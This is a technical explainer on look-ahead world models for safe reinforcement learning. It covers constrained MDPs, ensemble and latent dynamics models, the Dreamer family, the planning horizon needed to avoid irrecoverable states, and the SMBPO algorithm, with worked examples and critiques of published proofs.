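# Look-ahead world models for safe policy learning

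## What is a look-ahead world model, and how does it learn to predict?

A look-ahead world model is a learned model that predicts what would happen to an agent over several future steps if the agent kept behaving as it does now. The agent may be a robot, a driving system or a program that plays a video game. For each step, the model predicts the agent's situation, the reward it would collect, any harm that would occur and whether the episode would end. Engineers then use these predictions to adjust the agent's behaviour. If many predicted futures end in a crash, the adjustment makes the choices that led to the crash less likely, ideally before a real one happens.

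The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. Most of its terms come from that field.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, which holds whatever matters for what happens next, such as positions and speeds. The agent picks an *action* $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns a *reward* $r_t$, a number that scores the step. The agent's *policy*, or actor, is a function $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ is the function's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. *A Tutorial on World Models and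 Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a sequence of such steps in the real environment a *trajectory* and uses *rollout* only for a sequence that a model generates. This distinction is useful, though many papers ignore it.

Learning aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, set it to 0.997 in their learning system DreamerV3. A reward 100 steps away then keeps about 74% of its weight, whereas at 0.9 it would keep almost none. The choice also matters for safety, because a low discount factor gives little weight to later harm.

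To improve a policy, one common method follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to move $\theta$ so that the expected return $J(\theta)$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in the state $s_t$. The formula multiplies that change by the return that followed, so actions with high returns become more likely and the rest become less likely. (Many programs leave out the factor $\gamma^t$.) Samples of states, actions and returns are enough to apply the formula, without the equations of the environment.

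Those samples are noisy, since a good return may be due more to luck than to the action. To reduce this noise, *actor-critic* learning trains the policy (the actor) together with a *critic*, a learned estimate $v(s)$ of the total future reward from a state. It replaces $R_t$ in the gradient with the advantage, $R_t - v(s_t)$. If the return is 8 but the critic's estimate for that state was 10, the action did worse than usual and its probability should fall. The critic can also estimate the total reward after the last recorded step, which lets the agent learn from short stretches of experience.

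### Why trial and error usually needs an accident

In *model-free* learning, an agent learns only from real interaction, so every term in the policy gradient comes from an action the agent took. If no trajectory contains a fall down the stairs, no return includes the penalty for one, and the gradient doesn't steer the policy away from the stairs. The critic's estimate for the top step likewise comes from visits to that step or is a guess based on states that look similar. The agent therefore has to fall more than once to learn to avoid the stairs, because one bad return among thousands of noisy ones barely changes the average.

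In 1990, Schmidhuber reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* on a simulated cart that had to keep a pole upright. The learner had separate outputs for four kinds of failure, two for hitting either end of the track and two for dropping the pole. In each of five runs, it needed at most 750 failures before its first trial of over 30,000 steps. He compared this with a learner from 1986 that needed more than 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps. The improvement is large, and accidents in a simulation do no damage, but several hundred of them would still rule the method out for a real machine.

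*Model-based* learning adds a predictor of the environment and moves much of the practice into it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that trial and error in the model does no real-world harm. They also note that a critic is tied to the policy whose data trained it, whereas a model of the environment does not depend on any policy. An agent can therefore use the model to test a new policy before acting on it.

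A world model may still need a real accident to learn from, because without data on falls it has no good grounds for predicting one. But a few recorded falls can teach it what happens at the edge, and any number of simulated rollouts can then pass near the edge without another real fall. The recordings can also come from a source other than the agent. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent purely on a fixed set of existing recordings, partly because running a half-trained robot in the physical world is often unsafe. A model-free agent usually has an accident before it learns to avoid one, but demonstrations or hand-written safety rules can prevent this.

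### What the model predicts

In the notation of this field a world model is a probability distribution over what comes next:

$$p_\phi(s_{t+1},\, r_t,\, c_t,\, d_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $d_t$ marks the end of the episode, and $c_t$ is the *cost*, a signal for harm or danger that is separate from reward. For instance, the cost could be 1 when a robot hits someone and 0 otherwise. The formula is close to the one in *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail and how to defend them. Some models leave out parts of it. Luo and colleagues note that designers often write the reward function themselves, so the model only has to learn how one state leads to the next.

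Oh complains that "world model" now also covers large networks that contain predictive regularities but have no separate function that can be run forward. Safe policy learning needs that function, and its predictions must depend on actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes programs that generate plausible video unless their predictions change in the right way when the robot's actions change. The paper expresses the prediction over a *horizon* of $H$ steps as the distribution of states $x_{t+1}$ to $x_{t+H}$, given the present state and the actions from $a_t$ to $a_{t+H-1}$.

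Few agents can observe the true state. A camera, for example, does not show what is behind a door. The model therefore builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions, keeping some facts and dropping others. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. Training the model to predict only reward does nothing to preserve that fact, which is a good argument for training it to predict cost as well.

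With a cost signal, the task becomes a *constrained Markov decision process*. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, state it as follows, for a single kind of cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b$$

The agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a set limit $b$. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but then the designer must decide in advance how much progress outweighs an injury. A limit is easier to state and defend, but it applies only to the average cost. Leaving discounting aside, if a fall has a cost of 1 and $b$ is 0.1, a policy can fall once in every ten episodes and still meet the limit. When an algorithm computes both expectations inside a world model, as Huang and colleagues do, meeting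 the limit in the model ensures meeting it in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### A rollout of three steps

In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot moves along a corridor that ends at a staircase. The state is the robot's distance to the top step and its speed. In each one-second time step, the robot can accelerate by 0.5 metres per second, brake by the same amount or hold its speed. The reward is the distance covered in metres. Going over the edge incurs a cost of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

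| Step | State | Action drawn from the policy | Predicted next state | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Chance that the episode continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m, 1.0 m/s | accelerate | 2.5 m, 1.5 m/s | 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 m, 1.5 m/s | hold speed | 1.0 m, 1.5 m/s | 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.0 m, 1.5 m/s | brake | 0.0 m, 1.0 m/s | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the first state, 4 metres at 1 metre per second, comes from a real observation. The policy takes it as input and might assign a probability of 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking. A random draw then selects accelerating. The model uses the state and action to predict that the robot will be 2.5 metres from the edge. That prediction becomes the state for step 2, and the process repeats until the end of the horizon. Because each later step builds on a prediction, errors carry forward,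 a problem called compounding error.

The policy brakes in the third step, but too late. The discounted reward of the rollout is $1.5 + 0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.81 \times 1.0 = 3.66$, and the discounted cost is $0.81 \times 0.90 \approx 0.73$. If the policy instead draws hold, brake, brake, the robot stops 2.5 metres short of the stairs with a reward of 1.45 and no cost. The first rollout has a much higher reward, so only its predicted cost counts against it. Because the discounted cost is summed over the whole rollout, it also counts against the first action, two steps before the model predicts any cost.

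The actions in the table come from the policy itself, so the rollout forecasts the agent's own future, and the forecast changes when the policy does. Real systems do the same on a larger scale. The version of SafeDreamer that trains a safe actor starts from stored observations and runs 15 steps, drawing every action from the actor. DreamerV3's prediction horizon is 16. A planner instead uses the model to try out many candidate action sequences, including ones the policy would never produce.

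In some recent robot systems, the predictor also supplies the actions, so there is no separate policy. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks that take past observations and an instruction in words, and output future observations and the actions that lead to them. One design predicts the observations and actions together. Another first predicts how the scene should unfold, then uses an inverse-dynamics model to work out which actions would bring that about.

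Such a design is convenient for control but makes harm harder to foresee. A network that predicts the future from the instruction may learn to predict that instructions are usually carried out, since most demonstrations in its training data succeeded. This is an inference, but Hafner and colleagues guarded against a related fault in Dreamer 4 (2025), whose policy sits inside the same network as the world model. They let the policy's part of the network read the world model's part but blocked the reverse direction, a step they call crucial, so that the task can influence predictions only through the actions taken.

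### Fitting an ensemble of probabilistic networks

Learning to predict is mostly ordinary supervised learning. The agent's records contain triples of state, action and next state, and the model learns to predict the next state from the state and action. When there are few states, it can do this by counting. If braking at a certain spot led to a stop in 80 of 100 recorded cases, the model estimates the probability of stopping there as 80%. Luo and colleagues describe counting as the classical method and note that its estimates converge on the true probabilities as data accumulate. When positions and speeds are continuous, no state recurs exactly, so a neural network has to generalise between cases.

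The simplest network gives one predicted next state, and training reduces the squared distance from what really followed. A *probabilistic* network gives a distribution instead, usually a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\phi(s,a)$ and covariance $\Sigma_\phi(s,a)$. Training then proceeds by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters under which the recorded outcomes were most probable. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write the resulting loss as

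$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\mu_\phi(s_n,a_n) - s_{n+1}\right]^\top \Sigma_\phi^{-1}(s_n,a_n) \left[\mu_\phi(s_n,a_n) - s_{n+1}\right] + \log\det \Sigma_\phi(s_n,a_n)$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error divided by the network's predicted variance. The second part grows with that variance. Suppose the network predicts a speed of 1.5 and the robot moves at 1.7, so the squared error is 0.04. With a predicted variance of 0.01, the loss is $4 - 4.6 = -0.6$. With a variance of 1, it is 0.04. With a variance of 0.04, equal to the squared error, it drops to about $-2.2$, the lowest value possible for that error. The loss therefore penalizes predicted variances that are too small or too large, and it is lowest when they match the size of the network's actual errors.

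That spread captures randomness in the environment, such as a floor that is sometimes wet. This is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as when nobody has ever driven the robot on gravel. The Gaussian network does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues warn that its predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, so the variance may be tiny even when the prediction is unreliable.

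Their remedy is an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task. They trained five networks, each on its own data set, made by drawing recorded transitions at random, with replacement, until the set was as large as the original. On average, such a draw misses about 37% of the records and repeats others. The networks still agree where data are plentiful, because each has enough examples to learn from, but where data are scarce, each set has different gaps. The networks then extrapolate differently, and their disagreement signals epistemic uncertainty.

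Chua and colleagues use the ensemble to roll out a set of possible futures. They start with many copies of the current state, called particles, and move each one forward by sampling from a network's prediction. In one variant, each particle keeps the same network throughout. The spread among particles that share a network then reflects randomness, and differences between networks reflect lack of knowledge, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately. In a simulated running task, the method needed one eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both strong model-free methods of the time. It chose actions by planning and had no cost signal. Safety researchers adopted the model and added cost as another output.

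### The recurrent latent model and its loss

An ensemble over positions and speeds presupposes that someone has measured positions and speeds. Many agents have only a camera. Predicting every pixel of every future image is slow, and most pixels do not matter. The Dreamer family of systems, to which DreamerV3 belongs, therefore predicts in a compressed *latent* space with a *recurrent state-space model*. Three of its parts carry the state forward:

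$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ is a memory that the network updates at each step from the previous memory, the previous latent code and the last action. The encoder $q_\phi$ uses the new image $x_t$ to produce the code $z_t$, and the dynamics predictor $p_\phi$ predicts the same code from the memory alone. Other small networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, whether the episode continues and, in SafeDreamer, the cost. A decoder reconstructs the image.

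While the agent has real observations, the encoder turns them into codes and the predictor learns to predict those codes. A rollout has no images, so the predictor's guesses replace the encoder's codes, and actions are the model's only new input. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts this kind of model to search for situations in which a trained agent would fail, describes this as a switch from a posterior, a belief formed after looking, to a prior, a belief formed before looking.

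DreamerV3's loss, with SafeDreamer's cost term added, looks like this for a recorded sequence of $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ln p_\phi(x_t) - \ln p_\phi(r_t) - \ln p_\phi(d_t) - \beta_c \ln p_\phi(c_t) + \beta_{\text{dyn}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \beta_{\text{rep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\Big]$$

The first four probabilities all depend on $h_t$ and $z_t$, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

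- The *observation* term $-\ln p_\phi(x_t)$ is large when the decoder fails to reconstruct the image. It keeps the latent code from throwing away the content of the scene.
- The *reward* term does the same for the reward.
- The *episode-end* term trains a yes-or-no prediction of whether the run stops here.
- The *cost* term $-\beta_c \ln p_\phi(c_t)$ penalises the model when it gave low probability to the cost that really occurred. The weight $\beta_c$ sets how much this matters next to the other terms.
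- The *dynamics* term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the encoder's code and the predictor's guess. It holds the encoder fixed and moves the predictor, so it is the term that teaches the model to foresee. Its weight is 1.
- The *representation* term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ measures the same divergence but holds the predictor fixed and moves the encoder, towards codes that are easier to predict. Its weight is only 0.1.

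The last term has a small weight because an encoder that produced the same code for every image would be perfectly predictable but useless. Hafner and colleagues also stop both divergence terms from affecting training once they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits of information), so that training focuses on the prediction terms once the dynamics are good enough.

Rare harm contributes little to such a sum. Suppose a cost of 1 occurs once in a thousand steps. A cost predictor that ignores the scene and always gives a probability of 0.001 has an average loss of about 0.008 nats per step. Even perfect prediction of every accident could save no more than that, while the objective gives no benefit for reducing the divergence terms below a whole nat. Unless $\beta_c$ is high or the training data contain extra accidents, learning to recognise danger therefore barely lowers the total loss. This is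 arithmetic and not an experimental result, but it fits what Huang and colleagues found when they varied parts of SafeDreamer. The reconstruction term and the size of the latent state strongly affected how far the system could reduce cost. Their explanation is that the agent becomes safer when the model predicts the safety-related parts of the state accurately.

In DreamerV3, all this happens while the agent acts. The agent collects experience, the model trains on it, the actor and critic train on rollouts, and the improved actor collects more experience.

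### From the model network to Dreamer 4

Internal models predate machine learning, and Hou and colleagues trace the term to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. In classical artificial intelligence, programmers wrote the model by hand, which works when they can write down the rules. *Business World Model* (2026) describes how Fikes and Nilsson, in 1971, encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, then planned by searching through the resulting states.

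Schmidhuber's 1990 system learned the rules instead. One recurrent network, the controller, chose actions, and another predicted all of the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" signals. The system then adjusted the controller's weights to reduce pain, using gradients backpropagated through the predictor. In an extension, the pain outputs estimated the discounted sum of all future pain, making them in effect a cost critic.

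He also described ways the scheme could fail. The model may be wrong, or it may forget one region of the environment while it learns another. The controller may also settle on a single action that an imperfect model favours, and never gather the data that would correct the model. He called this last failure deadlock, and it can still happen when an agent trains on its own predictions.

In that paper Schmidhuber used the term "model network". The phrase "world model" appears in the title of another paper from the same conference, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, by Thrun, Möller and Linden, who looked ahead through a chain of model networks, one for each action in a plan. *On Learning to Think* (2015), Schmidhuber's later account of the work, explains that in a noisy environment these early predictors learned roughly the average of the possible outcomes, which may never occur itself.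 If a robot either stops two metres before the stairs or lands two metres beyond them, the average puts it on the top step, where it never ends up. Networks that predict distributions avoid this problem.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the phrase "world model" back into general use with an experiment about avoiding harm. In a scenario of the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs and the agent scores by staying alive. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die in the next frame. A controller with only 1,088 parameters learned to play entirely in the predictor's simulation of the game. In the real game it survived for about 1,100 steps on average, well above the 750 required to solve the task.

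The result depended on a setting that controls how random the predictions are. With the randomness turned down, the controller scored 2,086 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below random play. The monsters in the model had stopped shooting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this work as the first to learn successfully in a latent space from pixels at scale.

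The Dreamer systems later trained the actor and critic on latent rollouts across many kinds of task. By 2023, DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and had collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, though it needed a great deal of play. In 2025, Dreamer 4 also collected diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it trained without interacting with the game. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The world model first trains on video, only a small part of which needs to come with recorded actions. The policy and the reward predictor then learn from the recordings. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning inside the model. The published design has outputs for actions, rewards and values but not for cost, so a version for safe policy learning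 would have to add a cost output.

By 2026, most robotics world models in the survey by Hou and colleagues predict video, and some have become learned simulators in which large robot policies train further after their first round of imitation. These models inherit the abilities of large video generators, including the ability to produce realistic images, but Wang and colleagues caution that a realistic image may hide errors of cause and physics. They see a different risk in models such as MuZero, a game-playing system that predicts only rewards, values and promising moves. Such a model doesn't need to reproduce the scene, so it may leave out a hazard that never affected the score.

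## How far ahead must an agent look to avoid a danger?

The delivery robot in the staircase example braked in its third step and went over the edge anyway. Its mistake came one step earlier, when it was 2.5 metres from the stairs and held its speed. A one-step prediction at that point would not have shown the fall, because it came later. To avoid a danger, an agent has to look ahead at least as far as the longest possible delay between the choice that makes the harm certain and the harm itself.

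### Harmful, irrecoverable and safe states

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) sort states into three groups. A *harmful* state, which they call a safety violation, is one that the engineer specifies in advance, such as any position in which a robot has fallen over. An *irrecoverable* state is not harmful itself, but every sequence of actions from it leads to a harmful state. All other states are *safe*, because at least one sequence of actions from each avoids harm forever. An action is unsafe if it leads to a harmful or an irrecoverable state.

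The engineer lists only the harmful states. Listing the irrecoverable ones would require knowing the dynamics, such as how well the brakes grip, which the agent is supposed to learn.

The same idea has other names elsewhere. Roboticists speak of inevitable collision states, a term that *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies to aircraft that cannot stop in the air. An aircraft flying up a valley that is too narrow to turn in may be in such a state long before it reaches the rock. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, use the term *viability kernel* for the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure at all times. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a formula that expresses the idea as a number:

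$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

Here $h$ is positive in harmful states and zero or negative elsewhere. The formula finds the highest value of $h$ that each policy reaches when starting from $s$, then takes the lowest of these values. If the result is positive, every policy reaches a harmful state at some point, so $s$ is harmful or irrecoverable.

### A car that brakes too late

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs $20/8 = 2.5$ seconds to stop and covers $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres in that time. If someone is standing in the road 30 metres ahead, the car's state is safe. At 24 metres it is irrecoverable, although the car has not hit anyone yet. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the stop takes 25 steps.

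Suppose the agent looks 10 steps ahead and its policy is to hold its speed. Each rollout then covers one second and 20 metres. While the person is more than 20 metres away, every rollout ends before the collision, so the predicted cost is zero. The agent first predicts a collision when the person is 20 metres away or slightly less, at least 5 metres after the last point at which braking could have prevented it. If the agent brakes as hard as it can from 20 metres, the car still hits the person at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} \approx 8.9$ metres per second, or 32 km/h.

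With constant-speed rollouts, 14 steps would be enough to prevent this. They cover 28 metres, which leaves room for the 2 metres the car travels between predictions. But the agent also has to know whether braking will work, which takes a longer rollout. If the person is 24.9 metres away and the car brakes at once, a 14-step rollout ends with the car still moving and the person unharmed. The collision comes after more than 2.3 seconds, so the agent needs nearly the full 25 steps to learn that braking could not have prevented it.

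The required horizon is therefore the longest time for which any evasive action can postpone the harm. It depends on the environment rather than the algorithm. If a wet road halves the braking force, the horizon doubles to 50 steps, and it doubles again if the engineer halves the length of a step.

### How large a penalty makes every unsafe action unattractive?

Thomas and colleagues assume there is a number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a harmful state within $H^*$ steps. For a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second on a dry road, $H^*$ is 25. The assumption rules out dangers that are certain to arrive but can take arbitrarily long.

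They then change the reward. An agent that enters a harmful state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step, while all other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest discounted return that the agent can obtain after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They prove that if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

then in every state, every safe action has a higher $Q^*$ than every unsafe action.

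The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect the maximum reward for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin. Its return is then the discounted sum of those rewards minus the discounted sum of all the penalties:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\max} \;-\; \frac{\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\, C$$

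After a safe action, the agent can stay among safe states forever. Even if it receives the minimum reward at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the highest possible return after an unsafe action to be smaller than this and solving for $C$ gives the condition above. Since an optimal policy always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$, it never takes an unsafe action when a safe one is available.

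The proof is off by one step. The unsafe action takes a step, and up to $H^*$ more can pass between the irrecoverable state and the harm, so the agent may collect $H^*+1$ rewards before the first penalty. The exponent should therefore be $H^*+1$, though this correction makes little difference when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The table gives both versions for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its last column converts the published bound into a single penalty with the same total value, $C/(1-\gamma)$. For comparison, an agent that earned the maximum reward forever would have a return of 100.

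| $H^*$ | $C$ must exceed (published) | $C$ must exceed (exponent $H^*+1$) | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 0.286 | 0.299 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 153 | 15,120 |

In the row for 25 steps, a reckless driver collects at most 22.2 in discounted reward before the crash, and a penalty of 0.286 per step after the crash exactly cancels that reward. The bound grows exponentially with $H^*$ because discounting shrinks late penalties. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H^* = 100$, $C$ must exceed 37,000. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a closely related result, in which the smallest sufficient penalty also depends on the maximum time to failure, the rewards and the discount rate.

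Engineers cannot simply choose an enormous penalty, because a high penalty can lengthen training. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) found this in a small grid world with a lava hazard, where a low penalty led to unsafe behaviour. One way around the exponential growth is to impose the penalty earlier. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) adapts the penalty method to irreversible states, such as a robot lying on its back, and gives the agent slightly less than the minimum reward as soon as it enters one. Any small margin is then enough, because no period of high reward comes before the penalty. Something has to label the irreversible states, however. The method finds the point of no return in a recorded run by binary search, which takes about ten labels for a run of 1,000 steps.

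### Planning for the worst of several predictions

The proof so far uses the true dynamics, which the agent doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues therefore consider a model $\hat T(s,a)$ that outputs a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call the model *calibrated* if the set always contains the true next state. The agent then computes values by assuming the worst member of the set at every step:

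$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward including the penalty. Applying this formula repeatedly converges to a single solution. The true next state is always among the candidates, so the worst candidate is never better than the true one, and $\underline{Q}$ therefore never exceeds the true $Q^*$.

If $C$ is above the bound, every unsafe action has a true value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, so its pessimistic value is below that level too. Therefore, if the agent finds any action with a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest pessimistic value is guaranteed to be safe.

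Suppose the data show only that the car's brakes can slow it at between 7.5 and 8.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is then between 23.5 and 26.7 metres. If the agent starts braking 26 metres away, the car will collide in the worst case, so the agent has to start earlier. More data would narrow the range and let it brake later.

This guarantee applies only if some action reaches the threshold, which may not happen far from the recorded data. The set must be large there to be sure of containing the truth, so the worst case is usually bad. Thomas and colleagues call it plausible that some action reaches the threshold in the states the agent has already visited. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. The next state will be safe, but the agent may find no action there whose pessimistic value reaches the threshold.

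### The SMBPO algorithm

Their practical algorithm is called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. It extends MBPO, an earlier method that trains a policy on short rollouts and has no special treatment of safety. After collecting some initial data with random actions, the program repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode in the environment and store the result.
2. Refit an ensemble of Gaussian networks, of the kind that Chua and colleagues introduced, to all the stored data.
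3. Find the lowest and highest rewards so far and recompute $C$ from the formula.
4. Start from stored real states and roll out $H$ steps with the policy, using a randomly chosen network at each step.
5. Update the critic and the policy on a mixture of real and imagined steps.

Whenever a real or imagined step ends in a harmful state, the critic's target is $-C/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of all later penalties. The engineer supplies a function that decides whether a state is harmful, so the program can recognise a fall in a rollout without learning from examples what a fall is. The network only has to predict the body's positions correctly, whereas in the staircase example the model also had to learn to predict the cost.

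$H^*$ is unknown, so $H$ has to be chosen using an estimate of it. Ideally $H$ is larger than $H^*$, but prediction errors build up over longer rollouts. The critic somewhat reduces the need for a long horizon. Once it has learned that a state leads to a fall, a rollout that ends in that state counts as bad even though the fall lies beyond the horizon. In the braking example, a 10-step rollout with an accurate critic could therefore warn the agent in time. The critic learns such values only if the stored and imagined data include the states between the end of the rollout and the danger.

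Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended with a violation if the robot fell or, for the half-cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have implicitly added a safety objective to the reward. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $H$ to 10, which worked slightly better than 5. They ran every algorithm with five random seeds.

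The researchers compared SMBPO with plain MBPO, MBPO with the bonus restored, and four model-free methods. One of these four, Recovery RL, switches to a second policy when a safety critic's risk estimate is too high. The other three (a Lagrangian method, SQRL and RCPO) build the estimated risk into the training objective. The researchers plotted return against cumulative violations. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than the model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. When the researchers fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning, as the theory predicts.

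The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a model. All the model-free methods used a separate discount factor for safety, which the researchers chose from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For the hopper, the discount factor was 0.6 and the risk threshold was 0.3. A certain fall three steps away therefore has a discounted risk of $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$, below the threshold. These safety critics reacted only about two steps before a certain fall, while SMBPO's rollouts ran for ten steps. Part of SMBPO's advantage may come from this longer view, which a safety critic with a higher discount factor would share. However, the tuning procedure, which came from the Recovery RL paper, gave 0.5 or 0.6 for every robot even though 0.7 was available.

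### Where the program departs from the proof

The theorem uses the worst prediction in the ensemble, but SMBPO uses the average. Thomas and colleagues tried the worst case and found that averaging worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and discouraged exploration. Suppose four of five networks predict that an action leads to a future worth 50, and the fifth predicts a fall worth $-10.6$. The worst case is below the threshold of 0, so an agent using it would need to find another action, but the average is 37.9, so an agent using the average may well go ahead.

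Later evidence supports their worry about exploration. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared pessimistic and optimistic estimates of the same transition probabilities. In a simulated aircraft task, the pessimistic estimates did not produce the safer policy. The agent found a mediocre route early, and the system kept it there because every less familiar route had wider error margins.

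The predicted set also fails the theorem's condition for a more basic reason. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the networks' mean predictions as the set of possible next states. In a continuous space, these few points will almost never include the exact next state, so the model isn't calibrated in the strict sense. Using a region around each point could make it calibrated, but that would require a way to choose the region's size.

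Another difference comes from SMBPO's learning method, Soft Actor-Critic, which adds a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy's choices. Massiani and colleagues prove, for deterministic dynamics with finitely many states and actions, that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the strictly constrained problem, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. If the weight on entropy is 1 and an unsafe action is worth 10 less than a safe one, the policy still chooses the unsafe action about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the safe one.

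However, the same paper shows that above a finite penalty, the policy's most likely action agrees with the constrained solution, so a robot that always takes that action after training stays safe. Entropy also moves the preferred path away from danger. In a grid world with a cliff, policies with a larger entropy weight stayed farther from the edge, took longer to reach the target, and were more robust to random disturbances to their actions.

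### When the outcome is partly a matter of chance

The definition of an irrecoverable state assumes that an action always has the same result. On a road with patches of ice, almost any state carries some risk, but few make harm certain. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for such cases in an appendix but leave experiments to later work.

They call an action *p-irrecoverable* if the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at least $p$, even with the best possible behaviour afterwards. Otherwise it is *p-safe*. They then assume that after any p-irrecoverable action, harm occurs within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does. Under these conditions, they argue, every p-safe action is worth more than every p-irrecoverable one if $C$ is positive and exceeds both of the following:

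$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p} \qquad \frac{r_{\max}(2-q-\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{\gamma^H - p}$$

This works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. Otherwise the first denominator is zero or negative, and for rewards between 0 and 1 no positive penalty satisfies the inequality behind the formula. Yet Thomas and colleagues also say that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which would make the condition impossible to meet.

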